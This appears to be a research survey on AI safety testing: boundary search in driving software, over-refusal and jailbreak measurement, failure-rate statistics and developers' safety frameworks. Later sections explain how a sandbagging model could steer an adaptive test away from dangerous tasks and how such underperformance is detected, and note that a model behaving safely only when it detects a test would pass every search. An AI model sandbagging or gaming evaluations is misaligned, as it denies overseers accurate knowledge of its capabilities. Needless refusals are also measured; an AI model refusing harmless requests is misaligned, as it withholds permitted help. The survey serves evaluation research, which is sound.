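The strict score on *Humanity's First Exam* combines 16 answers into one result, which makes easy questions more useful for comparing models. If a model's mistakes are independent and it has a 95.8% chance of getting each answer right, it has an even chance of getting all 16 right. The combined result contains no more information than the 16 separate answers. Measuring reliability on easy questions still takes many runs, which an adaptive test is designed to avoid.

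## Mapping where safe behaviour turns unsafe

Worst-case search gives a developer a list of failures but doesn't show how far they are from ordinary use. A car that leaves the road on one sharp bend may be dangerous on many ordinary bends, or only on bends no engineer would build. To find out which, some testers map the border between inputs a system handles and inputs it doesn't.

### Boundary value testing

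Software testers have studied the borders where a program's behaviour changes since the 1970s. A program usually treats a range of inputs the same way, and programmers tend to make mistakes where one range meets the next, for example by writing "over 65" when they meant "65 or over". Boundary value testing checks nearly identical inputs on either side of such a border.

Testers usually find the borders by reading the program's specification. Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto (2022), in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*, automated the search. One of their test programs converts a number of bytes into a readable file size. It converts 99,949 into "99.9 kB" and 99,950 into "100.0 kB". They score each pair of inputs by

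difference between the outputs / difference between the inputs

The simplest measure of output difference is the number of extra characters. "100.0 kB" is one character longer than "99.9 kB", so two adjacent inputs that give these outputs score 1. The inputs 99,949 and 99,951 also give these outputs but score only 0.5 because they are 2 apart. Two inputs that both give "100.0 kB" score 0.

Many high-scoring pairs are harmless because the output is supposed to change somewhere, so a person has to decide which ones matter. One pair exposed a bug. The program returns "1000.0 EB" for one very large number but crashes on the next whole number, because it tries to read a seventh unit from a list of six.

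The evidence that boundary testing finds more bugs than random testing is mixed. Dobslaw and colleagues cite an early study that favoured random testing and later ones that favoured boundary testing. In a more recent comparison, the best method took half of its tests from the boundaries and half from inside the ranges.

### Finding a border by halving

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h when a box falls onto the road. The software takes half a second to apply the brakes, which then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. The tester doesn't know these figures, but can place the box at any distance in a simulator and see whether the car hits it.

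The tester starts with a success at 40 metres and moves the box 8 metres closer each time until the car hits it. After that, each run halves the remaining range, as in the doctor's search through the tumours.

| Run | Distance to the box (metres) | Result | Where the border must be (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Stops | Below 40 |
| 2 | 32 | Stops | Below 32 |
| 3 | 24 | Stops | Below 24 |
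| 4 | 16 | Hits | 16 to 24 |
| 5 | 20 | Hits | 20 to 24 |
| 6 | 22 | Stops | 20 to 22 |
| 7 | 21 | Stops | 20 to 21 |
| 8 | 20.5 | Hits | 20.5 to 21 |

The true border is at 20.7 metres. The search locates it to within half a metre in eight runs, while moving the box half a metre at a time would have taken 40. It ends with a safe/unsafe pair, in which the car stops for a box at 21 metres and hits one at 20.5.

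The border is useful because the tester can compare it with what is physically possible. Even if the software reacted instantly, the car would need 13.8 metres to stop, so no software could avoid a box closer than that. Crashes between 13.8 and 20.7 metres are due to the half-second delay. A worse version of the software that took 1.5 seconds to start braking would have its border at 34.6 metres. A search for the worst crash might put the box right in front of the bumper, where both versions fail.

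### DeepJanus

Riccio and Tonella (2020) applied this idea to machine learning in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*. Their tool, DeepJanus, searches for pairs of similar inputs where the system handles one correctly and the other incorrectly.

A road can vary in too many ways for a tester to halve a single distance. DeepJanus instead uses an evolutionary algorithm, which makes small random changes and keeps the most promising results. It starts with pairs of roads that the car can drive and bends them a little at a time. For each road it calculates a margin:

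margin = half the lane's width − the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane

The margin is negative if the car leaves its lane. DeepJanus tries to reduce the product of the margins for a pair of roads. Margins of 0.5 and 0.4 metres give a product of 0.2, and margins of 0.1 and 0.1 metres give 0.01. If the car stays in its lane on one road and leaves it on the other, the product is negative and the pair is on the border.

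A second score rewards pairs whose two roads are close to each other but far from the pairs already found. In early trials without the reward for variety, the search tended to get stuck and cover only a tiny part of the border.

Riccio and Tonella compared two versions of a simulated driving system. They trained the poor driver on a single winding road and the good driver on that road and 30 other types of road. To judge whether the roads at the border were realistic, they checked the tightest bend on each against American highway guidelines. Of the 229 failing roads at the poor driver's border, 56 met the guidelines. Of the 142 at the good driver's border, only one did, and by less than half a foot. Almost all the roads where the good driver started to fail were therefore unrealistic.

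The contrast was weaker for software that reads handwritten digits. People correctly read 82 of 90 images that a classifier with 84% accuracy misread at its border, and 69 of 90 for a classifier with 99% accuracy. Even the better classifier failed mostly on digits that people could read, although people were less confident about these digits.

DeepJanus selected these inputs because they were on the border, so the shares are not failure rates. The good driver might also fail on a realistic road that the search never reached.

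*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) describes Mimicry, a more recent tool that directs its search at particular boundaries instead of relying on untargeted random changes.

### Starting from success

Most tools for testing driving software change the road until the car fails and discard the roads it drives successfully. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) looks for hidden failures on those discarded roads. Its tool, GenBo, keeps the road the same and changes the car's starting position, direction and speed.

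GenBo begins with two similar starting states from which the car stays in its lane for at least 12.5 seconds. It makes both states harder, in up to three steps, by moving the car off-centre, speeding it up or turning it away from the direction of the road. If the car then fails from both states, GenBo halves the sequence of changes until it finds a pair with one success and one failure. In one such pair, which shared the same starting position, the car stayed in its lane when it started at about 24 km/h but left it when it started at about 27 km/h.

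Better driving systems had fewer of these pairs. GenBo found 10.7 on average for the least trained model, 5.9 for the best trained one and 1.3 for an autopilot with full knowledge of the track. An ordinary evolutionary search found 5.2, 0.8 and none for the same three systems.

Biagiola and Tonella then had the autopilot drive from the failing states, and retrained two of the models with its driving as extra examples. With GenBo's pairs, the average success rate on eight new tracks rose from 18.8% to 32.5% for one model and from 8.8% to 32.8% for the other. The ordinary search's pairs raised the rates only to 19.5% and 22.8%, but GenBo had supplied several times as many pairs, so its larger gains may have come from more data rather than better data. Each model retrained on GenBo's pairs still failed every run on three of the eight tracks.

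A pair's results can also change from run to run, because small differences in the simulator's timing affect the car. Biagiola and Tonella kept a pair if one state succeeded and the other failed in at least two of three reruns, then used it if this happened at least once in ten more reruns. This check is lenient, because two identical states that each have an even chance of success would give opposite results in half of all reruns.

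### A border defined by the probability of failure

In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) object that a safe/unsafe pair can lie deep inside a mostly safe region. Suppose a car has a 2% chance of failing from every starting state on a straight road. If a tester runs the car once from each state in 1,000 neighbouring pairs, about 39 pairs will contain one success and one failure. None of these pairs marks a border, because the risk is the same everywhere.

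Sharifi and colleagues therefore define the border by a failure probability that an expert chooses, such as 10%. At that threshold, the border is where the success probability p drops to 0.9, well before the halfway point. To judge whether an input is near it, they take the share of nearby inputs that failed, calculate a confidence interval for that share, and find the end of the interval that is further from the threshold:

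score = distance from the threshold to the further end of the interval / the larger of the threshold and (1 − threshold)

Lower scores are better. In their example, where the threshold is 5%, an input whose neighbours fail between 5% and 15% of the time scores 0.10/0.95, or 0.105, and one whose neighbours fail 40% to 60% of the time scores 0.55/0.95, or 0.579. An input with few tested neighbours has a wide interval and so a high score, which stops a single lucky pair from counting as a border.

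The method was tested on driving software that had to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front. The search varied both the driving scene and the output of the software's obstacle detector, because a detection error may be harmless in one scene and cause a crash in another. The results could help engineers build a monitor that takes over when the scene and detector output approach a dangerous combination.

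Each input had 29 values, and each simulation took about five minutes. The new method evolved scenes and detector outputs separately and combined them for testing. The table shows how many distinct inputs near a 10% border each method found with about 1,300 simulations, averaged over ten searches.

| Score required | Random search | Ordinary evolutionary search | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
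| Below 0.05 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| Below 0.10 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| Below 0.20 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

The new method had its biggest lead in the bottom row, where the requirement was loosest, but that row is weak evidence. With 95% intervals, an input with ten tested neighbours and no failures among them scores just under 0.20, so it counts as near the border. The row above is more convincing because the whole interval has to lie between 1% and 19%, which requires at least 35 tested neighbours. Separate neighbourhoods for 167 inputs would require more than 5,800 simulations, so many of the inputs must share results.

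### Requests that look harmful

A chatbot's safeguards also have a border between the requests it answers and the requests it refuses. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* describes two kinds of error there. In a jailbreak, the model treats a harmful request as safe, and in an over-refusal it treats a harmless request as harmful. A test containing only harmful requests can't detect over-refusals.

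Testers can write pairs of prompts that differ in one important way, even though they can't find a midpoint between two sentences. In some pairs from *Safety for Whom?* (2026), both prompts name the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to persuade people. Other prompts put alarming words in harmless settings, such as "liquidate assets" in venture capital. Training on the pairs sharply reduced needless refusals, and the model still refused most harmful requests.

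Wording alone can also change whether a model refuses. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Llama 2 7B refused 59% of the resulting prompts and GPT-4o mini refused 3.8%.

Anonto and colleagues checked how consistent the refusals were by comparing each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts the model had accepted. They scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and the accepted ones, then counted the refusals whose score exceeded a threshold. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals exceeded the threshold, compared with only 0.4% of Qwen's.

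That contrast is hard to interpret, because the score measures differences in processing, not how often a model accepted one paraphrase and refused another. Some refusals may also have been reasonable, since the researchers kept only paraphrases that three safety classifiers were unsure about, with a combined risk score between 0.3 and 0.7.

Borderline prompts are also the hardest to grade. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses two judge models from different families because judges may disagree systematically about borderline answers. It also warns that measured over-refusal rates depend heavily on the benchmark and the judge.

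The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that borderline inputs can also guide automated attacks on safeguards.

### An attacker that also wins by provoking refusal

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method called Self-RedTeam. The method discourages blanket refusal by rewarding the attacker when the defender refuses a harmless request, as well as when the defender gives a harmful answer.

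One language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker is given either a harmful request, such as writing a program that deletes government files, or a similar but harmless one, such as writing a program that reads public government files. It rewrites the request to mislead the defender, and gets an extra reward if the rewrite doesn't change whether the request is harmful. Half of the starting requests are harmless, so a defender that refused everything would lose half of the contests over refusal.

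The researchers tested the trained models on disguised requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark.

| Model | Harmful answers to harmful requests, before and after | Refusals of harmless requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 0.8% → 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 0.8% → 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 0.8% → 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 1.6% → 6.4% |

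Harmful answers fell by 33 to 46 percentage points. Needless refusals rose by at most five points, but their rate roughly tripled or quadrupled. The models mostly became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. On XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless requests are not disguised, all four models refused slightly less often.

Another safety method, LLM-LAT, made Llama-3.1-8B stricter with harmful and harmless requests alike. It nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

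The reward for provoking refusals did not prevent over-refusal on its own. When the researchers removed the step in which each side reasons privately before writing, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 52.8% of the disguised harmless requests, compared with 93.6% under the full method.

They also prove that if a simplified version of the game reached an equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing strategy, the judge would rate every answer safe. The trained models were far from that point. A multi-message attack still succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B in 66% of cases, down from 76%.

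### Failures the map leaves out

In the braking example, suppose the car switches sensors when an obstacle is 26 to 30 metres away, and always hits the box in that range. None of the eight runs tests those distances, so the tester would still find the border at 20.7 metres but would wrongly assume that every greater distance was safe. Confident errors can form similar pockets, surrounded by inputs that the system handles well.

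A tester who knows of one failure can search outwards from it to find where the failures stop. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) developed such a method in *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs*, assuming at first that all failures lie in a single region with no dents or holes. They cite earlier work that found failures more often in blocks or strips than at scattered points. When failures are scattered, tracing the edge around one of them reveals nothing about the others.

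The work also grows quickly with the number of values that can vary. One version of the method searches in 2d + 2^d directions, where d is the number of values. That is eight directions for two values, but about 537 million for the 29 values in the driving study. Random sampling has a similar problem. If a failure occurs only when each of the 29 values is in a particular half of its range, about one random input in 537 million will trigger it, compared with one in four if only two values matter.

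A search can also miss parts of the border far from where it began. DeepJanus reduces this risk by starting from many different roads and adding new ones during the search. Self-RedTeam starts from a fixed collection of requests and rewards the attacker for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, so it may never explore a kind of harm missing from the collection.

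## Which search supports which safety claim

A company that releases a model usually makes some claim about the model's safety. It may claim that the model is safer than an older one, that a dangerous capability is below a set level, that the model fails less than once in a million uses, or that no attacker within certain limits can make it fail. Even an accurate adaptive test score, list of successful attacks or map of a boundary may support only some of these claims.

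### "This model is safer than that one"

Prompts that a model fails about half the time are useful for comparing models. Suppose one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 random prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, the chance is only 23%. On prompts where the riskier model fails half the time, the same halving of the odds of failure gives the safer model a failure rate of one third, and about 105 prompts per model are enough.

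Short adaptive tests can reproduce a long benchmark's ranking of models. They did so with about ten items on three of the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied. But a tester who relies on borderline prompts to compare two models has to assume that the model that does better on them also does better on easy ones. The ranking also doesn't show whether either model is safe enough to release.

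### "Its dangerous capability is below a set level"

A licensing exam is used to determine whether a candidate is above or below a pass mark, and the candidate's exact ability matters less. Computerised versions, which *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2011) describes as mastery tests, need a cut point, a way to choose items and a stopping rule. They often use the items that are most informative at the cut point instead of at the candidate's estimated ability.

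Fisher information alone doesn't show whether it is better to centre an AI model's test items on the level set as dangerous or on the model's own ability. Take a 20-item test in which every item has a discrimination of 1. If every item's difficulty equals the dangerous level, a model exactly at that level passes half the items on average, and a model two units weaker passes 12%. A tester who clears any model with five passes or fewer will clear the dangerous model 2% of the time and the weaker one 97% of the time. Centring the items on the weaker model's ability and clearing any model with 14 passes or fewer works almost equally well, clearing the dangerous model 2.5% of the time and the weaker one 98% of the time.

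However, the second test contains no task as hard as the set level. It relies on the fitted curve's prediction that a dangerous model would pass 88% of the easier tasks. If the dangerous model also slips on 15% of tasks, whatever their difficulty, the second test will clear it 39% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the test centred on the set level. That test also provides direct evidence of how the model handles tasks around that level.

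A mastery test can stop early by comparing two possibilities, such as that the model is one unit above the level or one unit below it. On an item at the level, the stronger model would pass 73% of the time and the weaker one 27%. Each pass multiplies the odds that the model is the stronger one by 2.7, and each failure divides them by 2.7. If the tester flags the model when passes outnumber failures by three and clears it when failures outnumber passes by three, each of the two models has less than a 5% chance of getting the wrong verdict. Clearing a dangerous model is the worse mistake, so the tester might clear a model only when failures outnumber passes by five, which reduces the chance of clearing the stronger model to below 1%.

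#### A model that fails on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than one could, can steer an adaptive test away from the dangerous tasks. Suppose the set level is 1 and the first item has difficulty 0, with the same assumptions as in the earlier example of the adaptive loop. If a model deliberately fails the first three items, its estimated ability falls to −0.40, then −0.74, then −1.04, so the fourth item is about two units easier than the set level. If the model then answers as a weak model would, the test will settle on a precise but wrong estimate.

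A sandbagging model can't steer a test that keeps its items at the set level, but it can still fail every item. The tester then at least has the model's attempts at the relevant tasks and can look for signs that it failed on purpose.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well people can detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. Another team had to identify those two without knowing the password. After 160 person-hours of reading answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, it classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones.

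The testers did slightly better when they could also train the models, classifying two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored every sandbagging model's full performance. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging before measuring a capability. They caution that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model adopts on its own.

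Another approach is to look for scores that are too low. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test should score at about chance, so a score well below chance suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this idea from neuropsychology on small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E 32% of the time and option F 26%. Such a pattern might reveal sandbagging even when the score looks normal.

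A model's written reasoning can also reveal that it is underperforming on purpose. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) analyses 2,419 deliberately wrong answers and finds that the models had explicitly decided in their reasoning to answer wrongly. This check doesn't work on a model trained to underperform without reasoning about it. Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, work differently from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception, according to the review of earlier work in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

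### "It fails less than once in N uses"

A claim about the failure rate requires knowing how often each kind of input comes up. Suppose 90% of the requests to a chatbot are ordinary and it fails on 2% of them, while the other 10% are tricky and it fails on half. Its overall failure rate is 6.8%. A tester who picks 50 requests of each kind would expect one ordinary failure and 25 tricky ones, a raw failure rate of 26%. The tester chose more tricky requests to find more failures, but that choice makes the raw rate nearly four times too high.

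To correct this, the tester can weight each result by the input's share of use divided by its share of the test.

| Kind of request | Share of use | Share of test | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Tricky | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 25 | 5.0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 26 | 6.8 |

The 6.8 weighted failures in 100 tests match the true rate of 6.8%. In general, for n tests,

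estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of (result × chance of the input in use / chance of selecting it)

where the result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. In this example the weighted estimate has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for 100 random requests, so choosing the inputs made the estimate more precise.

Weighting works only if every input that could fail has some chance of selection. A boundary-seeking test that always takes the 100 inputs with p closest to one half gives all the others no chance, and no weight can correct for that. A very small chance is also a problem, because one failure on an input selected at a thousandth of its natural frequency counts as 1,000.

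#### Active testing

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) used weighting to evaluate classifiers when labels are expensive. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the size of the classifier's error on each unlabelled input. The software then picks inputs at random, with chances proportional to the predicted errors, and a person labels them. If the predictions were perfect, one label would give the exact average error, because every input's error divided by its chance of selection would be the same.

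The best inputs for estimating a failure rate are therefore those with the largest expected errors, which needn't be near the halfway point. Active testing also needs different inputs from active learning. The mutual-information score gives no weight to questions whose answers are random, but errors on those questions still count towards the failure rate. In an experiment by Kossen and colleagues, choosing inputs by mutual information gave worse estimates than choosing them by total uncertainty.

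Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler image datasets, and about half as many on a harder one. When the classifier served as its own surrogate, it predicted almost no error on many of its confident mistakes, so active testing rarely selected them and did worse than random sampling on one dataset. A group of separately trained networks was a better surrogate because some of them made different predictions where the classifier was wrong.

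Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, made a low-compute surrogate by putting a few labelled examples in a language model's prompt. A surrogate with seven billion parameters could guide tests of a model with 70 billion. On four text-classification datasets, active testing reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. Active testing did poorly for one combination of surrogate, model and dataset, which the researchers traced to wrong labels. They also proposed a way to estimate the error from a single run, but its approximate 95% intervals were right only 88% of the time.

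#### When no failures turn up

If a system fails with probability f, the chance of no failures in n independent random trials is (1 − f)^n. For small f, this chance falls to 5% when f reaches about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of trials for the first three rows of this table.

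| Clean random trials | Failure rate is below | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 in 10 | 100 million |
| 299 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| About 3 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

A claim of less than one failure in a million uses requires about three million trials without a failure, and it still allows up to 1,000 failures in a billion uses. Much smaller tests can easily miss such failures. Kaur calculates that a model failing once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure.

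Repeated runs of the same task aren't independent trials. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that never broke a certain rule in 456 runs. Treating all the runs as independent would give an upper limit of 0.66% on the violation rate. But the runs covered only 114 tasks, and counting each task once raises the limit to 2.6%.

Human review can also make a clean record misleading. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers a rule that lets an agent act alone after ten approved actions in a row. Ten clean trials show only that the failure rate is below about 26%. If a reviewer had been rejecting the agent's bad actions, the record would also be weak evidence of what the agent does without a reviewer.

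Many published zero counts are hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines several developers' reports. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. In a Gemini report, each challenge allowed 5 to 30 attempts and counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Neither count can be used directly in the 3/n rule.

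The rule also treats all failures alike, although a tester may care most about kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a way to bound the chance that the next random input will reveal a new failure. Testing stops once the bound falls below a chosen threshold. The bound has to come from the test data, because a bound set in advance could only be 100% without assumptions about how rare the unseen failures are.

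#### Estimating failures too rare to see

Weighting can also help measure rare outputs. A tester can alter a model to make harmful outputs more common, then weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Angell and colleagues found that 1,000 weighted samples per prompt usually gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones.

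*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can fail badly if the altered model rarely produces some of the harmful outputs, because those outputs then get enormous weights. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem with methods that sample prompts. For the rarest outputs, these methods often find no prompt that produces the output, so they estimate its probability as zero.

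Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead tried to predict how risky the riskiest prompt in a large set would be from a smaller set. They calculated each prompt's chance of producing a particular harmful sentence from the probabilities the model gives to words, so they could measure tiny chances without millions of runs. They assumed that −ln(−ln r) rises linearly with ln n, where r is that chance for the riskiest of n prompts. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest prompts in the small set and extended it to larger sets.

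For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts reach a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 reach 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros in the risk has fallen by a third, from six to four, and the method predicts that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

| Riskiest prompt among | Chance of the harmful output | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
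| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases involving misuse. Across their wider set of misuse tests, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. Fitting a normal curve to all the scores made 72% of forecasts too low, which again shows how much predictions about the tail depend on the assumed shape of the distribution.

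The method assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model. The researchers checked its forecasts only for sets of prompts up to a thousand times larger than the original test. They expect it to work for billions of prompts but haven't tested it at that scale.

### "No attacker within these limits can make it fail"

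One successful attack within the stated limits disproves the claim that no such attack exists. The limits might cover the attacker's time, number of attempts, knowledge of the model and access to its tools. If they allow only 10,000 possible inputs and the system always gives the same response to the same input, a tester can prove the claim by trying them all. Testers can't try every input to a chatbot that accepts any message, so they have to rely on searches that fail to find an attack.

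How much a failed search proves depends on its chance of success if the model really were unsafe. Kaur calls this chance q₁, and uses q₀ for the chance that the same search would find harm in a model with acceptable risk. After a failed search,

new odds that the model is unsafe = old odds × (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If a search reports harm with probability 0.9 when a model is unsafe (q₁) and 0.1 when it is safe (q₀), a search that reports no harm divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If q₀ is 0.85, it divides them by only 1.5, because the search usually reports harm even when the model is safe. A high attack success rate against unsafe models therefore isn't enough to make a search informative.

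Testers can estimate q₁ by searching a model they know has the weakness. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never publish how often their search succeeds. The sandbagging game was such a test. Without using training, the testers caught only one of the two sandbagging models, and they accused all three harmless ones, so a clean verdict from them would have been weak evidence that a model was not sandbagging.

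An expert who tries 100 prompts, each based on the results of the last, has run one search, not 100 independent trials. A second trial would have to be a new search that starts afresh, for example with a different person. Applying the 3/n rule to the 100 prompts would also overstate safety, because the rule bounds the failure rate on random inputs, and an attacker needs only one input that works.

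### What developers' safety documents rely on

Google DeepMind (2025) describes a safety case as an assessable argument that a model's severe risks are acceptably low. A common kind is the inability argument, which holds that a model can't cause serious harm because it lacks the necessary capability. This argument depends on a claim that the capability is below a set level. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines an inability argument for cyberattacks.

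The large developers' safety frameworks also centre on set capability levels. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts by identifying the levels at which a model could pose a severe risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines a High and a Critical threshold, each with its own safeguard requirements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) said the new models were below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, but the company treated them as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

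A claim that a model is below a threshold can change with further testing. OpenAI first thought that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and after more evaluations it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company's framework treats any one-time measurement of a capability as a lower bound. That is right when a model may have failed a test for lack of good tools or prompts, but a lower bound can't show that the capability is below the threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

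Sandbagging would undermine these claims most directly. OpenAI's framework lists it as a research category, meaning it doesn't yet meet the company's criteria for formal tracking. An Anthropic risk report claims that the company's models have limited abilities in long software tasks, and has a section on whether sandbagging could distort that assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside review of such reports, and the reviewers could check how hard the company tried to bring out its models' abilities.

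Developers' public documents give much less support for claims about failure rates. In nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the nine gave the information needed to judge whether the trials were independent.

Searches for new dangers are also rare in the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% for open-ended red-teaming by outsiders. The framework mentioned expert red-teaming, but to confirm whether a model had crossed a known threshold.

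### Can combined searches fill the gaps?

A developer can use more than one kind of search, and Jones and colleagues support combining methods because each relies on different assumptions. Their forecasts depend on future prompts resembling past ones. A deliberate search for failures doesn't depend on this, but it can find failures too rare to matter and miss others by changing the wrong part of the input.

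Combining searches helps more when they miss different failures. Suppose one search misses a dangerous failure 10% of the time and another misses it 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 2% of the time. If the second search always misses what the first one misses, both miss it 10% of the time. *R-BED* recommends using the full range from 0 to 10% for two safeguards with these failure rates unless someone has shown that they are independent. The same arithmetic applies to searches. Two searches that share an automated judge will both miss any failure that the judge can't recognise.

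Independent searches would still leave some gaps. A chatbot might recommend a lethal drug dose in one out of a million replies to ordinary medical questions. Boundary-seeking would skip those questions, and an attacker would have no reason to try them. A random sample would need about three million such questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one lethal recommendation.

The inputs people send can also change after release, for example when a new group of users arrives. Weighted estimates and forecasts both depend on knowing what those inputs will be. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user requests and found that prompts within a benchmark were about three times as similar to one another as they were to the real requests. The real requests came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

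A model that behaves safely whenever it detects a test could pass every kind of search, whether it uses random prompts, borderline prompts or attacks, even if the model is unsafe in real use. Running a million more tests would add almost no evidence unless the model mistook some of them for real use.
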